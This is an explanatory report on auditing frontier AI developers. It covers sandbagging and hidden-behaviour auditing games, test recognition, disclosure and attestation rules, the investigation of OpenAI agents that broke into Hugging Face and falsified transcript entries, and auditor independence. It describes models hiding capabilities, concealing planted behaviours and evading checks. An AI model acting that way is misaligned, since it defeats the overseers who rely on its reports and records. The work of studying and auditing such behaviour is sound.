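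The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game on sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed in some tests. The other three were sound, though two of those three had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

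The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it had deeper access. The improvement came from a drop in false alarms, from all three sound models to two. The team caught one sandbagging model in each phase. It caught Oak and missed Cedar in the first, then caught Cedar and dropped its case against Oak in the second. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, counting those in a trial game, and a single blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

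In the first phase, the team used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and these pointed strongly to Cedar. But the team found it hard to establish what the probes were measuring, and the probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models. Access had given the team the right clue, but without a way to tell how far to trust it, the team set the result aside and reported that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

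Training worked better, as Cedar's scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct example from a test, which exposed its underperformance. But the same method also raised one sound model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so a rise did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider training more useful for removing underperformance than for detecting it. This may be enough for an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but one who wants to know whether someone deliberately hid an ability needs more evidence.

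The rules of the game excluded a useful kind of outside-the-box access. They barred the blue team from working out which original model each of the five came from, because comparing scores with the original could have exposed a drop in performance. The ban also contributed to a false alarm. One of the sound models, Yew, was a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted reference, padded to look larger. The team expected a large model to do better and mistook Yew's ordinary errors for sandbagging. With a truthful record of Yew's origin, the team would have had an explanation for those errors.

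### Larger tests with automated auditors

Games with human teams are slow, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents to investigate instead, and tested them on the Anthropic game among others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the approach to 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained to be less likely to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

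The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best set-up, in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text, without the usual conversation format. This was still black-box access, but a developer can withhold it, since an ordinary chat window doesn't offer it. Tools that used the model's internals did less well. On the easiest group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. On the hardest group, success averaged 22.2% across all tools.

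These rates can be applied roughly to the earlier example, where 20% of systems have a serious flaw. If an auditor that detects 35.5% of flaws issues a clean report, there is still a 13.9% chance that the system has one. At a detection rate of 58.0% the chance is 9.5%, and at 22.2% it is 16.3%. These figures probably make the agent look better than it would in a real audit, because a real auditor can't submit ten guesses and have someone pick out the correct one. Every model in the collection also had a planted behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

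White-box access may still be useful, because in many cases the tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. A tool for reading its internals picked up signals related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Agents also neglected black-box tools. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had to operate the plain-text tool itself, it never did so. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in ordinary training.

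*How to train your model organism* (2026) gave its auditing agent 15 turns and counted each use of a white-box tool as two turns. Black-box audits did much better on models that often stated their planted bias (correlation 0.79). The paper also argues that researchers should evaluate white-box methods together with black-box outputs, since anyone with access to a model's internals could almost certainly query it too. For an audit, the useful measure is how many more flaws the auditor finds with both kinds of access than with black-box access alone.

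Flaws are easier to catch when nobody has tried to hide them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two sound models. The three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, so the result is evidence only that the audit can catch overt sabotage. The auditors also worked for Anthropic, and an outsider with less access might not do as well.

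### Why deep access may not be enough

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models did so, and Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model might have been honest, or it might have recognised the test. More tests of the same sort would do little to show which, because a model that recognises one would probably recognise the others.

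Deeper access offers partial remedies. The model's reasoning text may mention being tested, though Taylor and colleagues designed their game with future systems in mind that might be able to underperform without first reasoning in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help distinguish good behaviour from test recognition. Records of what the model does in real use, which only the developer has, would be more informative still, because the auditor could compare them with its test results.

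The auditor may also fail to get the best performance out of a model that is hiding nothing. In the sandbagging game, the blue team tried sixteen different standing instructions, including Bible verses, to raise the models' scores. Models that were not sandbagging often improved as much as those that were, and the team never found a principled way to tell the two apart. Training is more powerful, but it can raise a score by more than the model was holding back. An analysis after the game found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on a hacking test by about 35 points, although Oak had been holding back only 13. An auditor who took the whole gain as evidence of a hidden ability would have overstated how much Oak was hiding.

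Staff time can also limit an audit. In the sandbagging game's second phase, the blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking test, the only test where Oak underperformed. It did not train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues believe that doing both would probably have corrected two of the three remaining mistakes. Four people working eight-hour days would need one working week to put in the first phase's 160 person-hours, which is longer than the outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have 640 person-hours in the 20 business days that the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

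Time also limits the value of other kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a few days cannot make much use of a large set of documents, so a developer could share many records and lose little by it. If the evaluation runs longer, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, and the evaluator may end up with a thorough account of a version that no customer will use.

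### Protecting trade secrets and security

Developers have reasons to resist deeper access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a list of weaknesses in a safety filter would help attackers. An auditor that works for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors.

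Some companies have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues report that Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, that methods such as input and output testing would always be better than direct access to source code for verifying an AI system's performance. They call the claim unsubstantiated. The later experiments give it limited support, because good prompting tools found more planted behaviours than tools for reading a model's internals. But the agents in those experiments had no company records, and in the Anthropic game the training data seems to have mattered a great deal.

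Most of the proposed safeguards let auditors work with sensitive material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe an API through which auditors could run white-box analyses on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the model. In one version, the auditor writes its tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits the tests to run on the real model and data. Designing an API that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem. Even if the weights are withheld, some results of an analysis may allow an outsider to reconstruct them. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and somebody has to decide whether the objection is justified.

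Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In company mergers, "clean teams" study confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. Working on site gives auditors more freedom than an API does, but it adds costs for travel, screening and escorts. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may have few employees who know how to run such arrangements, and that these employees may be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

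Access can also be staged, so that an auditor starts with what it clearly needs and gets more as questions arise. Common tools are accounts that expire automatically and permissions limited to a person's role. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items to only part of the audit team, and settling in advance when access may widen or narrow. These limits reduce the damage from a leak, but an auditor can't justify requesting a document it doesn't know exists. And if different people see different documents, the team may not notice that two documents conflict.

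Charnock and colleagues conclude that safeguards like these can probably control the risks, and that AL2 is already achievable. Their conclusion seems plausible for AL2, since developers have granted most of its parts before. For white-box access, their argument relies largely on comparisons with other industries, where a leak would not usually let a competitor or a hostile government run a copy of the product.

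The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret. If it works on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to see the questions and train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. One candidate is the secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, tested the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use. The enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues expect that such privacy tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale.

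## What the developer must disclose and how gaps are found

An auditor with generous access can still miss a record that would change its finding, because it cannot request a document it does not know exists. In the filter example, the developer could have withheld the engineers' note about English-only training without refusing any request.

Auditors can try to close this gap by asking specific questions, requiring the developer to volunteer anything material, or having someone at the company sign a statement that nothing relevant is missing.

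### Questions, duties and signatures

A specific question, such as "Has anyone tested the filter in languages other than English?", is hard to evade because the developer must either tell the truth or lie. But a truthful answer to a narrow question can still hide a problem. If nobody ran such a test but Polish users complained about the filter, the developer could truthfully answer "no" without mentioning the complaints. The auditor also bases its questions on the same ideas about what might go wrong that guided its tests, so the questions tend to miss the same problems as the tests.

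A general duty to volunteer material facts covers even those the auditor hasn't thought to ask about. Britain's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business buying cover to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask more. Under a 2012 Act, consumers need only take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts when they answer the insurer's questions. An AI developer is much more like the business, since it understands its own risks better than anyone who might question it. Being allowed to disclose just enough to prompt further questions would also suit a developer with secrets to protect. It could tell the auditor that a relevant training run exists, and the two sides could then argue about the details.

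A general duty to disclose leaves the developer to decide what counts as material. The developer may honestly misjudge this or bury the important fact among thousands of trivial ones. The Insurance Act addresses the second problem by requiring disclosure in a form that is reasonably clear and accessible to the insurer.

A signed statement of completeness gives a named person a reason to be careful, but it covers only what that person knows. Suppose that 20 developers out of 100 hold a damaging record that the auditor has not found. At 10 of them, the executive who signs knows about the record, and at the other 10 only an engineer does. Even if every executive who knows either discloses the record or refuses to sign, the other 90 will sign, and 10 of those 90 developers (11.1%) will still hold such a record. If the executives had to make enquiries first, and these uncovered half of the remaining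 records, the rate would fall to 5 in 85, or 5.9%. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires enquiries of this kind. Directors must state that they know of no relevant information that the auditor lacks, and that they have taken the steps they ought to have taken to find out.

### Representation letters in financial auditing

Financial auditors have long had management confirm its answers in a signed management representation letter. Two standards govern most of these letters, ISA 580 internationally and AS 2805 for audits under the American regulator, the PCAOB. Under ISA 580, the auditor must ask management to confirm in writing that it has provided all relevant information and access, and that it has recorded all transactions. AS 2805 has a longer list of confirmations, which covers the availability of all financial records, the completeness of minutes from shareholder and board meetings, and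 any fraud that management knows about. The chief executive and the chief financial officer normally sign the letter. It is dated the same day as the audit report or just before, so that it covers what management learned during the audit.

Under both standards, the letter counts as evidence but is not sufficient on its own. AS 2805 states that representations are no substitute for the procedures an auditor needs to support an opinion. ISA 580 adds that even a reliable letter does not reduce the other evidence the auditor must gather. An auditor who relied on the letter alone would only be repeating management's word to investors, who want an audit because they are unwilling to rely on that word.

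The letter is most useful where the auditor has little other evidence. AS 2805 gives the example of a plan to discontinue a line of business, which an auditor may have no way to confirm except by asking. The same may be true of a developer's intention never to release a particular model. Management also tends to think harder about a statement it must sign than about a remark in a meeting. If other evidence contradicts one of the statements, the auditor has to investigate and reconsider how far to trust the rest.

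Under AS 2805, management's refusal to sign the representation letter limits the scope of the audit enough to rule out an unqualified opinion, and ordinarily leads the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw. ISA 580 requires a disclaimer if management will not confirm that it has met its basic responsibilities.

Financial auditors can also check many of management's statements with outsiders, for example by asking a bank to confirm an account balance. AI auditors have fewer outsiders to ask. A cloud provider might know how much computing power a developer used, which could expose an undisclosed training run, but nobody outside the company is likely to know about an alarming internal test.

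### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5 in 2025 had a similar purpose. METR wanted to know whether the model could greatly accelerate AI research, survive and spread without human help, or sabotage its developer's work. It estimated that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours and 17 minutes, and judged this well short of what those dangers would require. That conclusion held only if the tests had measured what the model could do.

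METR used the checklist to ask OpenAI to confirm assumptions that METR could not test for itself. Broadly, these were that nothing in the model's training would make its measured performance or written reasoning misleading, and that nothing OpenAI knew about the model contradicted METR's understanding of it. The published report omits the exact wording, so outsiders can't check the terms for loopholes.

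The answers mattered most for the written reasoning, which METR read for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. If OpenAI had trained the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, a lack of such signs would have meant very little. METR could treat the reasoning as evidence because OpenAI gave an assurance that it had not done this. The conclusion therefore depended on both the tests and the assurance, and a false assurance would have weakened it even if METR had made no mistakes itself.

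METR asked for similar assurances when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report later that year. In one case, its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice a misunderstanding among its staff about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Such a mistake can happen without anyone being dishonest, and a signature alone would not have exposed it. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points.

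### Apollo Research's attestation rule

Auditors who work inside a company also hear things that nobody has formally disclosed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Under a rule quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists employee discussions and attestation among its general protocols for assessors.

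Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo cannot simply publish this. It can ask OpenAI to attest to the gap, and if OpenAI agrees, the engineer's remark becomes an official statement. If Apollo has access to the monitoring logs, it can also check them for the two missing weeks. If OpenAI declines and the logs are unavailable, Apollo can still tell readers that it asked for an attestation and did not get one.

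There are good reasons for some rule of this kind. An engineer may be repeating gossip, or may have seen only one part of a system. OpenAI can correct such errors, and a finding based on logs is stronger than one based on a conversation. Apollo can still use the engineer's remark as a lead to work out which records to look for.

The right to report a refusal is the most valuable part of the rule. In the earlier disclosure models, silence protects a developer when readers don't know whether there was anything to disclose. Once Apollo reports that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, readers know there was something to disclose, though they still can't tell whether the statement was false, confidential, or true and embarrassing. How much they learn will depend on how precisely Apollo can describe what OpenAI refused to confirm.

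The rule can also expose employees, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard when it requests an attestation. If only a few people knew the fact, OpenAI may be able to work out who mentioned it. A financial auditor does not need the client's permission to use what an employee says, though it should look for corroboration. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo only adds a note to its report, whereas a financial auditor normally cannot give a clean opinion when the client refuses to sign a representation letter.

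### The Hugging Face investigation: scope and visits

An investigation in the summer of 2026 tested a developer's disclosure in unusual detail. In July, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then examined the records on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and, in an appendix, how their evidence changed from one visit to the next.

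The parties agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already publicly proposed for investigations of this type. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, citing events in the incident to explain both dates. The investigators had no mandate to check whether the first event was the earliest of its kind. Almost all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later, partly because OpenAI had replaced the affected system on 6 July and, by its own account, erased the earlier messages in doing so.

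The agreement excluded several larger matters, so the investigators did not assess whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended or how well OpenAI had investigated it.

OpenAI planned for two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits because the investigators kept finding that their records were incomplete.

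| Visit | Main records | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work and 150,000 entries from a message board the agents used; later about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | How OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and what they left out; the full message data arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same records, about 285 transcripts in all | Most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts |
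| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300 | Parts of many transcripts; some communication outside the main message board |

After the first visit, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the limitations. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the data, saying that assembling everything would take substantially longer. It reversed that decision on 12 August, after the investigators had measured how much was missing.

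### How the investigators measured what was missing

The investigators could measure the gap because every agent that posted a message on the board should have had a transcript. During the second visit, Wijk and colleagues sampled 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found 3. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

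Financial auditors test for missing sales in much the same way. They start with delivery notes and check that each delivery appears in the accounts, because they would never find an unrecorded sale by starting from the accounts.

The low figure had an innocent explanation. OpenAI said it had chosen the first transcripts by searching for keywords linked to steps in the intrusion. Such a search finds the most obviously involved agents, so it does not necessarily favour the company, but it can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. For the third visit, OpenAI instead provided every relevant transcript that mentioned the message board.

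The investigators then traced another 100 messages. They found the author and exact action for 93, and a likely author for 6 more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. The first claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because with 99 of 100 messages attributed, one can be 95% confident only that the true share is above about 95%. The breadth of the new search is another reason to expect few omissions.

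Tracing can reveal a missing transcript only if the agent left a message on the board, and a larger sample would not remove this limit. The agents also communicated elsewhere. The investigators' scans suggested that this was a small minority of the relevant traffic, but they had no second set of records to measure it against.

### Altered records and artificial readers

Complete records were not necessarily accurate. The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%. The investigators found only small alterations that were easy to recognise as tests, but they could not rule out more skilful ones. The 7% is probably an underestimate, because the automated search missed some cases that the investigators later found.

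OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. But the agents had altered the transcripts, so the records could be wrong even if the attestation was true, because it covered only what OpenAI had done. In audits like this, a developer that attests to completeness would also need to say who or what could have changed the records, and it might not know.

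The investigators learned of the successful alterations only on the third visit. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its report would have omitted one of its three main findings. The report would still have included a warning that the data might be incomplete. That is much better than an unqualified report, but readers cannot learn from such a warning what is missing.

The new records were also long, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens, and some 130,000 hours to read 1,300 of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using an estimated $400,000 in free API credits. They say an investigation of this scale would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

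These AI readers were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made some of the behaviour sound more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not see it lie to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

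The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators had time to read. They ran twelve searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour. For three of these, including one on attempts to evade security checks, they say they could not read or use much of the resulting analysis from the final visit. Some of the underlying evidence that OpenAI had disclosed therefore had no influence on the finding.

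### Redactions and objections

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and labeled them as such. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved.

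The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers still can't check every step. For example, one calculation suggested that the transcripts had lost 7.5% of the agents' activity to technical resets. The investigators thought this was too high and estimated 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that concern about discouraging future investigations affected some of their editorial judgements, but they stand by their conclusions.

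Critics objected mainly to the audit's scope. In a letter to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited press reports that the company had dictated its terms and provided data on only one week. He added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information and whether it had given them data about the German site.

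The objection is compatible with the investigators' figures. They claimed to have nearly all the activity on one message board in one week, and their tests support that. But a reader who saw "well over 95%" without the scope might think they had examined nearly everything OpenAI's agents had done. California has since alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even perfect records from that week could not confirm or refute the allegation.

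The German posts also show why the choice of remedy matters. According to Blumenthal, the researchers who found the posts suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June. If so, the company knew of apparently similar behaviour before it agreed on the seven questions. None of those questions required it to mention the site, though a general duty to volunteer material facts might have.

Others objected to the working conditions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the short visits and the reliance on AI analysis, and quoted Greenblatt's complaint that the outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These criticisms are fair, though they come largely from the investigators' own account of their limitations. The investigators also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data when asked.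 OpenAI helped expose the gap in its own disclosure, and a less cooperative company could have ended the exercise on 31 July.

### Employees as a source

Employees can point an auditor to records it would not have thought to request. The Hugging Face investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data. Several of the researchers told them about related behaviour going back to May, before the period under investigation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

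Such interviews are most useful if the auditor can choose whom to see and the company does not learn who said what. Under the November agreement, Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore cannot privately tell Apollo about something that management would prefer to keep quiet. Boise State Public Radio also quotes Von Arx as saying that none of OpenAI's four outside assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would give them another way to learn about staff concerns.

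Anthropic chose a different default. In October, it told employees that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the architecture of its models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Under such a rule, employees know what they cannot discuss and do not need to seek permission each time they speak, but the rule does not by itself make the conversations confidential.

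Whistleblower laws offer only limited help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with suitable responsibility. The list does not include private auditors, so an employee who tells an evaluator about the same danger may have to rely on other laws or on any protections in the audit contract.

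### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak describes himself as OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public. It also said that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations,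 and that it was still committed to bringing in assessors. It has not published details of the alleged violations.

The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its models' internal design to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's report, identifies the outside researcher as Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* says the report did not reveal whom they were messaging.

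The three researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details of what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In their joint letter, reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

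The public evidence does not settle which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, and the researchers cannot easily rebut an accusation whose details they say they have never seen. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its designs, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish people who were too candid with an auditor, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

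Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to auditors. Wang said she was worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". An employee deciding whether to mention a problem to Apollo now knows that a colleague whose job included talking to METR was dismissed, and that he says the company cited how he did it. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, that employee has little way of knowing what staff were allowed to say. A written list of what staff may and may not tell an auditor, fixed before the audit begins, would make it easier to prove a real leak and harder to dismiss someone on a pretext.

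## Who selects and pays the auditor

Auditors, like employees, can suffer for being too candid, because the developer often selects them, may pay them or buy other services from them, and decides whether to invite them back. A reform may remove one of these sources of dependence but leave the others, and each can change a finding even if nobody writes anything false.

Suppose two honest auditors offer to test the chatbot filter from the earlier example. One always tests in a dozen languages, and the other specialises in elaborate English prompts. A developer that suspects a weakness in Polish can choose the English specialist, who will accurately report that the filter stopped nearly every attack. As the earlier calculation showed, a clean report is weaker evidence when the auditor was less likely to detect a flaw.

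Payment can narrow an audit even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. If the fee covers two weeks of work, the auditor may test only English and say so. Other business with the developer is more likely to affect the wording. If 8 attacks in 100 succeed, an auditor could defend calling this either "a weakness" or "a serious weakness". An auditor whose colleagues sell consulting to the developer has a reason to choose the milder phrase. Even an unpaid auditor needs to be invited back, which gives it a reason to leave out an embarrassing observation that isn't central to its conclusion.

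### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on selection and payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

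The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
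- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had readings repeated at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. The repeat readings showed widespread false reporting. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. A result just inside the limit passes, and probably attracts less suspicion than a very low one.

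The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. If the repeat readings were correct and auditors never reported a compliant plant as over the limit, the results imply roughly the following.

| System | Readings over the limit | Over the limit but reported as compliant | Chance that a "compliant" reading was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant selects and pays | 44.3% | 28.8% | 34% |
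| Reformed | 38.5% | 5.4% | 8% |

Under the same assumptions, auditors went from reporting about 35% of violations to about 86%, but they were still not completely honest. For airborne particles, they placed 39% of plants just inside the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

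The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off power when a plant was slightly over the limit, but it did one or the other in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

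### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment supports the package as a whole. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and firms working under both reported more violations at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Recruiting more honest auditors therefore can't explain the improvement. Higher income alone can't explain it either, since a firm with more money could have spent it on better work at all its plants.

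Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The accuracy bonus began a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus improved accuracy, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent backcheck, which is weaker evidence that backchecks help. There is no comparable evidence for random assignment or central payment on its own.

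Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could shop for a lenient one. If a plant had to accept its assigned auditor but nobody repeated the readings, the auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work. There is therefore little reason to expect an 80% reduction in false reports from an AI funding scheme that copied only the central payment.

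### Pollution readings and AI findings

A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement within days. Some AI findings can also be repeated. If an auditor reports that 2 of 100 attacks got past a filter, another team could rerun them, provided the developer keeps the same version available. But a conclusion that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer depends on how an auditor weighs incomplete evidence. Two honest teams could disagree, so a disagreement would not show that either had softened its report.

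Many of the Gujarat auditors appear to have invented readings, but there is no similar evidence about AI evaluators. The pressures on evaluators are more likely to affect what they test and what they leave out, and rerunning the published tests would not reveal that influence.

Paying for accuracy is harder still, because somebody has to know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person hiring a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Similarly, an independent body could mix AI models with planted flaws, like those in the auditing games, into real assignments and pay auditors partly according to how many of the planted flaws they found. This would require that auditors couldn't tell the planted cases from the real ones, which would be difficult to ensure if they were working inside a company they knew well.

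Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant for failing to submit an audit. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the sample submitted none in a given year. A developer with no legal duty to accept an auditor could refuse the one it was assigned.

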